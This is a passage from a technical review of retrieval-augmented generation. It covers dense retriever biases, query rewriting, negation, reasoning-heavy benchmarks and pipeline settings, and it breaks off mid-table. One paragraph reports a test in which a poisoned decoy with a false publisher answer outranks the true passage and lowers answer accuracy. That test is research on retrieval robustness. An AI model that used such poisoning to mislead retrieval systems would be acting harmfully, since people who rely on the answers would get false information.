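All these proofs allow any query vector. A retriever has to compute the vector from the words of a question, and most vectors may not correspond to any question that someone would write. A document whose vector has length 1 always has a query vector that ranks it first, but its retrievability is zero if no question produces a vector near that one. The $o_q$ in the definition of retrievability depends on what people ask, so it can't be derived from geometry.

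Questions also require far fewer sets than the theorems allow for. QUEST, a test collection whose questions combine categories ("Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels"), has 325,000 documents and about 20 relevant ones per question. There are $7.1\times10^{91}$ possible sets of 20, for which Weller and colleagues' formula gives 89 dimensions at a gap of 0.2. But the collection has only 3,357 questions, and for that many sets the formula gives 4 dimensions.

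Weller and colleagues reply that test collections are small because labelling costs money, and that users can pick out almost any group of documents with "and", "or" and numerical ranges. Agents that write their own queries with five or more conditions make this more pressing. But the answer sets of different questions overlap much less in ordinary use than in LIMIT. On Weller and colleagues' own measure of this overlap, LIMIT scores 28.5, while the four other collections they checked score between 0 and 0.6.

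When relevance has structure, retrieval can even be exact with a modest number of dimensions. WordNet arranges English words in a hierarchy from specific to general, and the task is to return every word above a given word. *Compact Geometric Representations of Hierarchies* (2026) does this without error in 152 dimensions, while an earlier hand-built embedding with 128 dimensions found 50.9% of the answers. A hierarchy of $n$ words has at most $n$ different answer sets, one for each word, and the answer sets of related words overlap.

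An existence proof also treats all queries as unrelated, but real queries come in groups with similar wording. "Bridges that opened before 1931" and "bridges that opened after 1931" differ by one word and have no answer in common. Under every theorem above, a suitable query vector exists for each of them. Only tests on actual text can show whether a trained encoder moves the vector far enough when that one word changes, because that depends on what the encoder has learned.

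## Controlled tests of retrievers: which texts score as similar

Researchers test what a trained retriever responds to by writing two texts that differ in one property and comparing their scores for the same question. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built such pairs from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia passages in which annotators marked facts as triples such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). A template turns each triple into a question, such as "Where was Albert Einstein educated?", whose answer is the last item in the triple. One sentence in the passage, the evidence sentence, contains both the name and the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues moved this sentence, replaced it or changed the text around it to vary one property at a time.

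Each test has 250 questions. For each question, let $\delta$ be the score of one text minus the score of the other. The paired t-test then computes

$$t=\frac{\bar\delta}{s/\sqrt n}$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average difference, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, a $t$ beyond 1.97 in either direction is statistically significant, and an average difference of an eighth of a standard deviation is enough to produce it. So a large $t$ means that one kind of text scores higher with great regularity. It doesn't tell anyone how many places in a ranking the difference is worth.

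### Short, early, literal and repeated

Fayyaz and colleagues ran these tests on six dense retrievers published between 2021 and 2023, all small BERT-type encoders. For the question "What series is Lost Verizon part of?", they compared two texts. One was a single sentence identifying "Lost Verizon" as an episode of *The Simpsons*, and the other added the broadcast date and plot after that sentence. The single sentence scored higher, and the retrievers favored short texts throughout.

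They also gave higher scores to facts near the beginning. For a question about the citizenship of Wonyong Sung, a passage listing people called Won-yong scored higher when the entry on Sung, a South Korean professor, came first than when it came last. (This is the position of a fact within its passage, not of the passage within the model's context.)

Literal matches also had a strong effect. For "When was Seyhun born?", a passage about "Seyhun" outscored the same passage about "Houshang Seyhoun", the fuller name of the same architect. For two of the six retrievers, Contriever trained on MS MARCO and Dragon+, the average difference across such pairs was about one standard deviation ($t$ = 14.37 and 16.62, respectively). Repeating a name had a smaller but still significant effect. A passage on where James Paul Maher was born scored higher when the sentences after the answer kept naming Maher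 than when they described his work as a hatter without naming him.

In all these pairs both texts contain the answer, so neither choice is a mistake. The single sentence on "Lost Verizon" is arguably the better passage for a RAG system, since it takes up less of the context. The preferences do harm when they outweigh the presence of the answer, so Fayyaz and colleagues also measured how much the answer's presence affected the score. In one pair, for the question "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", one text opened with the answer, the French town of Gonesse, and the other opened with Leonessa's location in Italy. The two Dragon models were the most consistent in scoring the text with the answer higher. A version of Contriever trained without labelled questions tended to score it lower. The effect of the answer was often weaker than the effects of length, position and wording.

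### A decoy against the answer

Fayyaz and colleagues then paired each text containing the answer with a decoy that lacked it, and combined the retrievers' preferences in the decoy's favor. For a question about the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the decoy gives the game's name twice and adds that the game received mixed reviews. The other text names the publisher, Ubisoft, in one sentence between two copies of the same four sentences about a Nigerian town. Each of the six retrievers scored the text with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of the 250 pairs.

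A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Contriever averages the vectors of all the tokens in a passage. Suppose the evidence sentence alone would score 1.0 and each of the eight unrelated sentences 0.2. If all nine are equally long, the passage scores (1.0 + 8 × 0.2) / 9 = 0.29. A decoy that names the game throughout might score 0.8. The passage with the answer would then score lower than the decoy, even though its one relevant sentence would score higher than anything in the decoy. The other five retrievers use the vector of a single summarising token, and Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that unrelated text dilutes it in much the same way. Dilution may also help explain the low scores on LIMIT.

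The combined test is deliberately unfair, and its figures are not failure rates for search. Dragon+ chose correctly in 1.2% of the pairs, but its recall@10 was 63% when Fayyaz and colleagues had it search 105,925 documents from the same source for the answers to 7,170 questions. Few real passages have one relevant sentence among eight about something else, and a pipeline that splits all text into 100-word blocks removes most differences in length.

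A retriever's preference between two texts also affects what the model reads only if it moves a passage across the top-k cut. In the bridge example, passage A, which has the date, scores 0.96, and passage B, next in line, scores 0.80. With $k=2$, the model would still receive A if A lost 0.1 for being long, but B would replace it if A lost 0.2. A paired test can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't rank its two texts against the rest of a store.

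Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 actual retrieval errors before designing the pairs. They noted a long document in 33 of them, mismatched names in 11 and a badly placed fact in only 2. Length is the most likely of these to matter in practice, though nobody counted how many successful searches also involved long documents.

Fayyaz and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini one document per question. When the document contained the correct answer, GPT-4o was right 93.6% of the time and GPT-4o mini 88.0%. With the decoy, accuracy was slightly lower than with no document, partly because the models sometimes replied that the document held no information. The widely quoted fall of 34% below the no-document level came from a different text, a decoy with a false answer added (Electronic Arts in place of Ubisoft). Five of the six retrievers scored this poisoned decoy above the text with the correct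 answer in every pair, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of pairs. The false answer caused the fall, and the retrievers' preferences would only help such a text reach the model.

There is little evidence on whether current embedding models, which are built on large language models, behave the same way. ReasonIR-8B, a retriever of this kind with 8 billion parameters, ranked the answer-bearing text higher in 8.0% of the combined pairs. ColBERTv2, which stores a vector for every token and so should suffer less from dilution, did so in 7.6%. Fayyaz and colleagues didn't run the single-property tests on either model, but they cite a 2024 study by Coelho and colleagues that found the same preference for early facts in RepLLaMA, a retriever built on Llama 2. Applying the results on length, literal wording and repetition to the embedding models that lead the rankings in 2026 would be a guess.

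### Rewriting the question

Many pipelines now have a language model rewrite the user's question before the search. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this removes the preferences. They used pairs of the same design to test four preferences in six retrievers, five of the earlier retrievers plus ColBERTv2. Simple rewriting lowered the average size of $t$ from 8.72 to 4.02 and the number of significant preferences from 21 to 13 out of 24.

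Two more elaborate methods lowered the average $t$ by less. In HyDE, which lowered it by 20%, a language model writes a passage that might answer the question, and the retriever searches with the embedding of that passage. Query2Doc, which lowered it by 30%, appends such a passage to the question.

But $t$ divides the average difference by a measure of spread, so it can fall either because the preference weakens or because the scores get noisier. To separate the two, Goyal and colleagues correlated the retrievers' scores with each property. After simple rewriting, the correlation with repeated words had more than doubled, and the correlation with the position of the answer had risen by 373% from a low starting value of 0.11. The correlation with length had fallen by 10%. They conclude that simple rewriting mostly adds noise, which lowers $t$ without removing the preferences.

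The rewritten questions make this plausible. They were one word longer on average, and a typical rewrite changed "When was X published?" to "What is the publication date of X?" Names stayed the same in only 72.5% of cases, which may have caused some of the noise. In the combined test, simple rewriting left RetroMAE at 0.0% and Contriever at 0.8%, and raised COCO-DR from 2.0% to 3.6%.

HyDE did more there, cutting the correlation with length by 56% and raising COCO-DR to 20.0% in the combined test, though RetroMAE and Contriever reached only 2.8% and 4.0%. In the single-property tests, however, it nearly doubled COCO-DR's average $t$. The best combined result, 26.0%, came from a version of HyDE whose language model was first trained on the original document behind each pair. That document contains the answer, so the result is weak evidence of how HyDE would perform on questions whose answers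 a system still has to find. HyDE can also search for the wrong thing. When asked where Cesare Mori was born, the language model wrote a passage about the death of Cesare Borgia.

None of these methods is a reliable fix. Developers would have to test HyDE or Query2Doc on their own retriever, and a lower $t$ alone would not show that the method had worked.

### Machine-written text

In 2024 Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers rank passages written by language models above human-written passages with the same meaning. In the latest re-examination, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 retrievers on 14 collections in which human-written passages have machine-written counterparts.

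Huang and colleagues looked at the top five results of actual searches, which is closer to what a model would receive than a comparison of two scores. They gave higher ranks more weight and subtracted the machine-written share from the human-written share. A value of −0.1 means that machine-written passages account for 55% of the total weight and human-written ones for 45%.

For the five retrievers trained mainly on questions with passages marked as relevant, the value was negative in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, from −0.01 to −0.34. The preference for machine-written text persisted when Huang and colleagues lengthened the machine-written passages, which had tended to be shorter. The other eight retrievers gave mixed results. Among the general-purpose embedding models, GTE favoured machine-written text in 13 of the 14 collections, while BCE favoured human-written text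 in 12. So dense retrieval doesn't always produce this preference. None of the 13 retrievers is built on a large language model, so these results don't show how the newest embedding models behave.

Huang and colleagues took three retrievers that had never been trained on relevance labels and trained them on MS MARCO. In 34 of 42 combinations of retriever and collection, the results moved towards machine-written text. Contriever's value on MS MARCO, for example, went from +0.28 to +0.01. The other eight moved the opposite way, most visibly Contriever on HotpotQA, which went from −0.27 to almost zero. After training, 38 of the 42 values were negative, which indicates a preference for machine-written text, though many were only slightly negative. Relevance training seems to pull retrievers towards a mild preference for machine-written text, even when they start with a stronger one.

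### How training could produce the preferences

A retriever can learn to distinguish relevant passages from others by any property that only the relevant ones share, even one unrelated to the question. If annotators tend to mark fluent passages as relevant, the retriever can lower its training loss by scoring fluent passages higher, whatever the question.

Huang and colleagues found such a difference in MS MARCO. A language model can predict the words of the relevant passages more easily than those of the rest, and it can also predict machine-written passages more easily than human-written ones. Predictability can't be the whole explanation, since its correlation with the retrievers' scores was only about −0.03, which accounts for roughly a thousandth of their variation. Huang and colleagues treat the difference in predictability as an example of a wider difference. Inside the retrievers,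 the average shift from irrelevant to relevant passages pointed partly in the same direction as the average shift from human-written to machine-written ones.

A training experiment by Huang and colleagues is better evidence. They kept the questions and relevant passages the same and changed only the wrong passages. When they used only wrong passages that annotators had marked as relevant to other questions, right and wrong passages came from the same pool, and the average value was −0.023. Adding lookalikes from the whole collection made it −0.097, and using only lookalikes made it −0.109. Training without lookalikes therefore weakened the preference, but it also made retrievers rank relevant passages less well, as in the work of Karpukhin and colleagues. It also changed how difficult the training was, and Huang and colleagues call relevance labels a plausible contributor, not the only cause.

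The preference can also be reduced after training by subtracting the component of each passage's vector along the human-to-machine direction. On average over five collections, this left ANCE with 10% of its original preference and Dragon with 67%.

The evidence that training causes the other preferences is weaker. Fayyaz and colleagues report that Coelho and colleagues found the preference for early facts appeared in an early phase of training and grew with training on MS MARCO. The dilution explanation for the preference for short texts is a conjecture about how encoders compress a passage, and it would apply whatever the training data. The preferences for literal matches and repeated names could come from the labels, because a passage about a person tends to repeat the name in the question, but no experiment described here tests that.

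Training also affects what an embedding model retains from the language model it was built from. *Fact Or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) compared 12 embedding models with their base language models on a test of factual knowledge. Every embedding model did worse, by 12 to 43 percentage points. So an embedding model built from a strong language model may still produce embeddings that don't separate true statements from false ones.

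### Negation

*NevIR* (2023) tests whether retrievers account for negation. It uses pairs of passages that differ only in a negation, and each passage has its own question. A retriever gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right passage first for both questions, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A retriever that ignores the negation ranks the same passage first both times and gets no credit. Retrievers can therefore score below chance, and in 2023 every tested retriever that represents each text as a single vector did.

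van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models on 1,380 pairs. People get essentially all of them right.

| System | Type | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | word matching | 2.0% |
| DPR | dense, small encoder | 6.5% |
| RepLLaMA | dense, built on a language model | 13.0% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | dense, built on a language model | 19.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | dense, undisclosed | 22.6% |
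| GritLM-7B | dense, built on a language model | 39.0% |
| Jina reranker v2 | reranker | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | language model as reranker | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | language model as reranker | 77.3% |

Larger base models help, but GritLM was the only dense retriever to beat guessing. Rerankers do much better, probably because they process the question and the passage together.

MS MARCO contains very little negation, so retrievers trained on it seldom have to distinguish a statement from its denial. This may explain the low scores. Training on NevIR's own examples raised one small dense retriever from 11.1% to 50.1%, but it then failed at ordinary search, scoring 0.06 on MS MARCO, where 1 means a relevant passage always ranks first. A compromise version scored 48.9% on negation and 0.20 on MS MARCO. Training on NevIR didn't help dense retrievers with questions that exclude something, such as which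 flowers other than tulips grow in the Netherlands, so they had probably learned the style of the examples more than negation in general.

In RAG, the damage depends on which passages are in the store. If it holds both passages, their scores will be close, and at $k=5$ both will often reach the model, which can choose between them. If the store holds only the denial, the retriever may return it as a good match for a question that assumes the opposite, and the answering model then has to interpret the "not" correctly. NevIR did not test recall in a large collection.

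### Documents that only reasoning connects to the question

Some relevant documents barely resemble the question. For example, a maths problem may need a theorem whose statement shares no words with the problem. *QReason* (2026) describes *BRIGHT* as a benchmark of such cases, with 1,384 questions from fields such as economics, psychology, mathematics and coding. Its usual score, nDCG@10, gives credit for relevant documents in the top ten, with more for higher ranks. A perfect ranking scores 100.

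Good results on ordinary search don't carry over to the reasoning-heavy questions in BRIGHT. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Embedding-4B averages 64.1 on ten standard retrieval collections but 16.3 on BRIGHT, slightly below the much older Sentence-T5-XXL at 17.4. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) gives a BRIGHT score of 14.5 for word matching with BM25. Retrievers trained for reasoning-heavy questions score higher: 24.4 for ReasonIR-8B, 25.5 for RaDeR and 27.2 for Seed-1.5. But ReasonIR-8B also chose the decoy in 92% of Fayyaz and colleagues' combined pairs, so progress on these questions has not removed the surface preferences.

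The highest scores come from systems in which a language model works on the question before the search. In *GEM* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter embedding model's score rises from 21.4 to 26.4 when GPT-4 first reasons about the question. Rewriting helps here because the language model can work out which theorem the problem needs and put its name into the query, a reason that doesn't apply to the surface preferences. The top entry on BRIGHT's leaderboard in June 2025 scored 40.3. *INF-X-Retriever*, which adapts the question first, scored 63.4 as of December 2025, according to its developers' project page. Both scores are for a whole pipeline rather than an embedding model.

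A retriever can also score low on BRIGHT because it finds relevant documents but ranks them too low. Castorini, a research group that maintains open search software, publishes both nDCG@10 and recall@100 for BRIGHT's biology questions. BM25 finds 42% of the relevant documents within its first 100 results. Reason-Embed, a 4-billion-parameter retriever trained for such questions, finds 92%, although its nDCG@10 is only 54. A reranker that receives all 100 results could move most of the relevant documents to the top, but a pipeline that passes on only the first five without reranking would lose many of them.

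## Experiments on pipeline settings: passage length, number of passages, reranking and choice of retriever

The developer of a RAG system chooses how long the passages are, how many the model receives, whether a reranker reorders them and which retriever searches the store. Researchers study these choices by changing one setting while keeping the questions and the answering model the same. Many grade the answers as well as the search results, and better search results don't always lead to better answers.

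### Troubleshooting procedures for a ship

Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, tested RAG on over 100 manuals for a naval system from the shipbuilder Fincantieri. Each manual contains hundreds of procedures, and an operator who sees a fault has to find the right procedure. They picked 25 sets of symptoms at random and wrote four questions about each. Two used the manuals' terms, and two replaced the technical terms with generic synonyms. One question of each kind also named the document that holds the procedure. The system cut the manuals into blocks of 400, 800 or 1,000 characters and gave the model the four blocks closest to the question.

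The block with the right procedure was among those four 41% of the time for accurately worded questions, usually in first place, and 19% of the time for inaccurately worded ones. The search never found the right block for 5 of the 25 accurately worded questions and 7 of the 25 inaccurately worded ones. The task is hard because the manuals are repetitive. For example, two entries describe the same symptom (a missing vibration reading), but the instruction in one is to check a cable and in the other to replace the sensor.

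These figures limit what any answering model could achieve. Let $r$ be the share of questions for which the model receives the right block, and $g$ the share of the remaining questions that it answers completely anyway. Even a model that never misreads the right block can give complete answers to at most

$$r+(1-r)\,g$$

of the questions. If the model could use only the correct text, $g$ would be 0, and the limit would be 41% for accurate wording and 19% for inaccurate wording.

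The answers were better than that. Rossi and colleagues checked by hand the answers of Qwen, a 7-billion-parameter model and the best of the three they tested. When the question was accurate and named the document, 64% of the answers contained every step of the procedure. With $r=0.41$, $g$ must be at least 39%. Similar procedures and the model's general knowledge account for part of $g$. When Rossi and colleagues deleted the right procedure but left the symptoms in the store, 36% of the answers were still complete, and with an empty store 28% were. If $g$ is 36%, the formula gives at most 62%, even if the model used every right block perfectly. More likely, the search also worked better than average here, because the 64% comes from the best configuration and the 41% appears to be an average over all of them.

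Seven of the 16 complete answers also included steps that were not in the procedure. The system shows operators the blocks behind each answer so that they can check it, but they can't use those blocks to confirm the procedure if the right one is missing.

Wording the questions imprecisely lowered the share of complete answers from 64% to 48%. Leaving out the name of the document lowered it to 44%, and doing both lowered it to 24%. An automatic measure of overlap in wording with the original answers would have hidden some of the losses. When the right procedure was missing from the store, average overlap fell by less than 10%, while the share of complete answers to accurate questions that named the document fell from 64% to 36%.

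### Passage length and overlap

Block length made little difference to the grades that three language models gave the answers, but it may have affected the search more. Searching the same blocks with the same question should always return the same result, yet for 20 of the 25 accurately worded questions, the search found the right block in some runs and missed it in many others. The three block lengths are a likely cause, although naming the document may also have changed the results.

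Passage length also affects how often a cut separates a fact from its explanation. If passages are $L$ tokens long and don't overlap, a cut falls inside a stretch of $m$ tokens with probability $(m-1)/L$. For a stretch of 40 tokens, that is 49% with 80-token passages and 15% with 256-token passages. Overlapping the 256-token passages by 32 tokens reduces the chance of splitting the stretch to 3%, but the store then holds 14% more passages, because a new one starts every 224 tokens.

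Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, counted how many answers were lost before any search took place. Muthyam split 20,958 Wikipedia paragraphs into non-overlapping passages and discarded very short leftovers. With 80-token passages, 23 of 500 questions lost their answer, compared with 3 at 140 tokens. This counts only the answer itself, so in the bridge example, a passage that kept "1931" but lost the name of the bridge would count as intact.

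Maiztegui and colleagues give an example of the harm done when a retrieved passage cuts off a list. The document listed three measures for evaluating forecasts, but the passage, as printed in their paper, stops after the second. The model named those two and added two others that were not in the document's list.

Experiments on overlap between passages have given conflicting results. On Indian government regulations, *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that an overlap of 32 tokens did better than none or 64 at all four passage lengths. With 256-token passages, it raised recall@5 for the evidence from about 0.87 to 0.90. But Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found no measurable benefit on Natural Questions, and in the chemistry tests of *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025)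 the average retrieval score mostly fell as overlap increased. Overlapping passages share text, so two near-copies can both rank in the top $k$ and displace a passage with new information. Regulations may benefit more because a clause often depends on the one before it, though this is a guess.

The best passage length also varies. A longer passage keeps more of the surrounding explanation, but its single embedding has to represent more text. In the tests on regulations, passages of 384 and 512 tokens did slightly worse than passages of 256, even though five 512-token passages give the model twice as much text as five 256-token ones. In the chemistry tests, relatively long passages did best. Splitting text by topic instead of by length can also help. In *Enhancing Retrieval Augmented Generation with Hierarchical Text Segmentation Chunking* (2025), grouping text into topical segments averaging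 512 tokens raised accuracy on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, from 60.2% to 63.8%.

### Number of passages

A larger $k$ gives the right passage more chances to reach the model, but it also adds distractors and makes the context longer. Let $R(k)$ be the share of questions whose context contains the answer, $a(k)$ the model's accuracy on those questions and $b(k)$ its accuracy on the rest. The overall accuracy is

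$$A(k)=R(k)\,a(k)+\bigl(1-R(k)\bigr)\,b(k)$$

Raising $k$ normally increases $R$. Accuracy can still fall if $a$ drops, and it barely changes if the extra passages contain answers to questions the model could answer without them.

Muthyam measured both sides of this with FLAN-T5-base, a small older model. The scores are averages over four passage lengths, with and without reranking. Exact match means the model's answer equals the reference answer after minor clean-up. The fifth column, exact matches divided by contexts that contain the answer, is a rough upper estimate of $a(k)$.

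| $k$ | Right paragraph retrieved | Answer in context | Exact match | Exact match ÷ answer in context | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% | 65% | 242 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% | 64% | 341 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% | 52% | 425 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% | 46% | 470 |

Raising $k$ from 3 to 5 put the answer in the context for another 4.7% of the questions, but exact match fell from 48.1% because the ratio in the fifth column dropped from 64% to 46%. Exact match would have stayed the same if the ratio had dropped only to 60%.

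Distraction is probably not the main reason. The software truncated prompts longer than 512 tokens, and the average prompt at $k=5$ had 470, so many must have reached the limit. The question came after the passages, so cutting the end of the prompt would have removed the question. The results are also too erratic for distraction alone to explain. With 140-token passages, exact match was 26.0% at $k=4$ but 45.4% at $k=5$. With 120-token passages, it fell from 49.6% at $k=3$ to 19.6% at $k=5$, even though the context contained the answer more often at $k=5$. Muthyam mentions truncation as one possible explanation.

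Newer models can handle more text, but they have limits too. In Bennani's tests with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, quality fell once the context exceeded about 2,500 tokens, or roughly ten passages of 256 tokens. Exact match peaked at longer contexts than similarity in meaning did. In *One Size Does Not Fit All!*, Anand, Santra and colleagues (2026) varied $k$, the number of passages, on HotpotQA, whose questions require linking documents. Answers kept improving as $k$ grew with BM25, but levelled off early with dense retrieval and reranking because the best passages were already near the top.

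### Corrupted results and repeated runs

To test how bad search results affect a pipeline, Muthyam also gave each retrieved passage a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being replaced by a random one. As that chance rose from 10% to 30%, the share of questions with the right paragraph among their passages fell from 71.1% to 56.1%, and exact match fell from 42.1% to 33.9%.

Most of this follows from the design. If one retrieved passage comes from the right paragraph, its chance of being kept falls from 0.9 to 0.7, a relative drop of 22%. The measured drop was 21%, and exact match fell by 19%, so the random passages seem to have done harm mainly by taking the right passage's place. The wrong passages a real search returns resemble the question more and can mislead the model in ways this test doesn't cover.

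Repeating the test three times at 20% corruption changed exact match only slightly. The standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points for two short passages and 1.4 for five long ones. The model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, so this variation came only from which passages the program replaced. The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. For a score near 48% on 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a difference of a point or two between settings may be due to chance.

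### Reranking depth

A reranker can raise recall without lengthening the context, because it changes which $k$ passages the model receives. How much it can help depends on how many candidates it scores. If it scores 100 instead of 50, it can promote a passage ranked 60th, but it needs about twice the compute and has 50 more chances to promote a passage that only looks relevant.

Anand and colleagues compared four ways of choosing five passages for the same answering model, GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters. FRAMES is a set of questions with several conditions, such as dates and quantities.

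| Retrieval | HotpotQA, low reasoning effort | HotpotQA, high reasoning effort | FRAMES, low reasoning effort | Seconds per HotpotQA question, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 25.5% | 30.2% | 14.2% | 0.11 |
| E5 (dense) | 38.5% | 45.5% | 18.3% | 0.33 |
| E5, then reranking of 50 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 19.4% | 1.04 |
| Split question, then reranking | 41.2% | 48.8% | 21.8% | 3.51 |

The first three columns of figures show exact-match scores. Reranking raised the HotpotQA score by about 6 points at both low and high reasoning effort. Switching from BM25 to E5 added 13 points at low effort, more than the model gained from high effort with any of the four methods.

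The last method splits the question into smaller ones and retrieves 50 passages for each, plus 50 for the original question. With three smaller questions, the reranker scores up to 200 candidates. The method helped on FRAMES but did worse on HotpotQA than reranking 50 passages. The larger pool may have contained more passages that seemed relevant but weren't, or the smaller questions may have been badly chosen. Anand and colleagues always retrieved 50 passages per search, so their results don't show how many passages a search can return before extra ones stop helping.

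A reranker also needs information that the retriever lacks if it is to improve results. The reranker in Muthyam's tests ordered passages by embedding similarity, much as the retriever already had. In the best configuration, exact match was 49.6% with and without it.

### Choosing or combining retrievers

*R³AG* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B with five Wikipedia passages from each of eight retrievers in turn. The table shows exact-match scores for some of the retrievers and for a router that picks a retriever for each question.

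| Retriever | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| BM25 | 48.7% | 12.9% | 17.9% |
| BGE-large | 57.0% | 34.5% | 27.5% |
| E5-large | 60.2% | 36.9% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 59.8% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| R³AG router | 62.2% | 37.8% | 29.1% |

The Qwen retriever has about twelve times as many parameters as E5-large but did slightly worse on all three sets. BM25 did worse than no retrieval, probably partly because of the prompts. With passages, the prompt told the model to answer from the documents, and without them it told the model to use its own knowledge. A model that follows the first instruction may drop a correct answer when the search fails.

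The effect of BM25 also depends on the answering model. It can help one model and harm another that starts with more knowledge. On all four question sets tested by Anand and colleagues, BM25 passages raised the exact-match score of GPT-OSS and lowered that of Gemma, a 26-billion-parameter model. On TriviaQA, GPT-OSS rose from 42.5% without retrieval to at least 53.3%, while Gemma fell from 55.8% to 52.1% or less.

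Hybrid retrieval avoids the need to choose one retriever, but when $k$ is small, each passage from one retriever leaves less room for passages from the other. Suppose the right passage is fourth in the dense ranking and absent from the BM25 ranking. Dense retrieval alone would return it at $k=5$. If the system alternates between the rankings, starting with the dense one, only three dense results fit, and the model never receives the right passage. This could explain why the hybrid of Karpukhin and colleagues helped on SQuAD but not on Natural Questions. Zhao and colleagues leave combinations of retrievers to future work, and Anand and colleagues didn't test any.

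### Choosing per question, including no retrieval

Zhao and colleagues trained a router on a large language model's ratings of the passages each retriever found for the training questions, and on how well Llama answered with those passages. For each new question, the router picks the best-matching retriever, or no retrieval, before any search takes place. It averaged 43.1% exact match, compared with 41.5% for using the best single retriever on each question set. The gain disappeared when they replaced Llama with Qwen3-8B and kept the router unchanged, with the router averaging 40.8%, slightly below the 41.3% of the best single retrievers.

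One TriviaQA question shows why skipping retrieval can help. Asked which English word comes from an old French word meaning sour wine, Llama correctly answered "vinegar" without retrieval. With passages from three retrievers, it answered "Sack", "Bastardo" and "Cheese". The passages were about a wine called sack, a grape also known as Bastardo, and a root of the word "cheese" that means "become sour". On another question, about the plant on the British threepenny coin, Llama wrongly answered "Thistle" without retrieval, but answered correctly when two dense retrievers found a passage that mentions the thrift plant. With BM25's passages on Canadian coins, it answered "Loonie".

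The router skipped retrieval for 37.8% of TriviaQA questions, 15.2% of Natural Questions and 9.5% of HotpotQA. Llama answered 76.3% of the skipped TriviaQA questions correctly. Its overall score of 62.2% implies about 54% on the rest, so the router had picked out questions that were easier for Llama. Zhao and colleagues don't report Llama's accuracy on the skipped questions when it was given passages, so we can't tell from the 76.3% how much skipping helped.

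Skipping retrieval can also lower accuracy. Adaptive-RAG, an earlier method that chooses between no search, one search and several, averaged 40.5% in the same tests, below the 41.3% from always using E5-large. But retrieval barely helped Gemma on FRAMES. In Anand and colleagues' tests, its exact match was 16.3% without retrieval and 17.8% with the best fixed pipeline. Its F1 score, which gives credit for partly matching answers, was higher without retrieval (26.1) than with it (24.3).

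Anand and colleagues also trained a router to choose both the retrieval method and the reasoning effort. With GPT-OSS on HotpotQA, it scored 53.2%, against 51.6% for the best fixed combination, and cut the average time from 4.4 to 3.1 seconds. Using the right answers to pick the best combination for each question would have scored 63.9%. A real router probably can't reach that figure, which counts a question as correct if any of twelve combinations answered it correctly, even by luck.

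### Settings that depend on one another

Testing one setting at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. On MuSiQue, another set of multi-document questions, high reasoning effort raised GPT-OSS's score by 0.5 points with BM25 and by 3.3 with reranking. Someone who tested only with BM25 would conclude that high reasoning effort barely helps. But testing every combination soon requires a large number of runs, since four passage lengths, three overlaps, four values of $k$ and four retrieval methods make 192 pipelines.

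In a large comparison by Maiztegui and colleagues, the failure rate averaged 24.7% for OpenAI's models and 35.4% for open models. But they paired OpenAI's embedding models only with OpenAI's answering models, so the difference could come from either component.

Most of these experiments also use either a single document collection or several collections based on Wikipedia. The three overlap experiments differ in their documents, retrievers and measures, so we can't tell from them which difference made overlap useful for the Indian regulations. To find out, someone would have to run the same retriever and measure on all three collections.

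## Experiments on the answering model: what it believes after reading retrieved passages

In experiments on the answering model, researchers choose the passages themselves instead of running a search. They ask the model each question once with the passages and once without, then compare the answers.

In these experiments, "belief" refers only to what researchers can observe, which is the answer a model gives and how confident it is. They measure confidence by the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer or by a number it states when asked. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) uses terms from the theory of belief revision. The prior $P_\theta(a\mid q)$ is the probability of an answer $a$ given only the question $q$, and the posterior $P_\theta(a\mid q,c)$ is its probability once the context $c$ is added.

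Reading a passage doesn't change the parameters $\theta$, so they are the same in both. If someone removes the passage and asks again in a fresh context, the model returns to its prior. If the earlier answer stays in the conversation, it becomes part of the context for the next question and may keep affecting the answers. The experiments described here don't test how long that effect lasts.

A model can also repeat an answer from a passage without believing it. If it repeats a false date, it may only be following an instruction in the prompt to answer from the documents.

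### Relevant, distracting and random passages

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li tested three models on 200 questions from each of four question sets. They classed a question as easy for a model if the model answered it correctly without any passage, and as hard otherwise. They then added one relevant, distracting or random passage. The random passages came from searches for other questions.

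The table shows results for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on TriviaQA. The base version has only learned to predict text, while the tuned version has also learned to follow instructions.

| Version | Passage | Easy: correct | Easy: declined | Hard: correct | Hard: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Relevant | 92.4% | 3.4% | 52.5% | 11.9% |
| Base | Distracting | 79.5% | 4.7% | 14.8% | 12.8% |
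| Base | Random | 89.4% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 19.0% |
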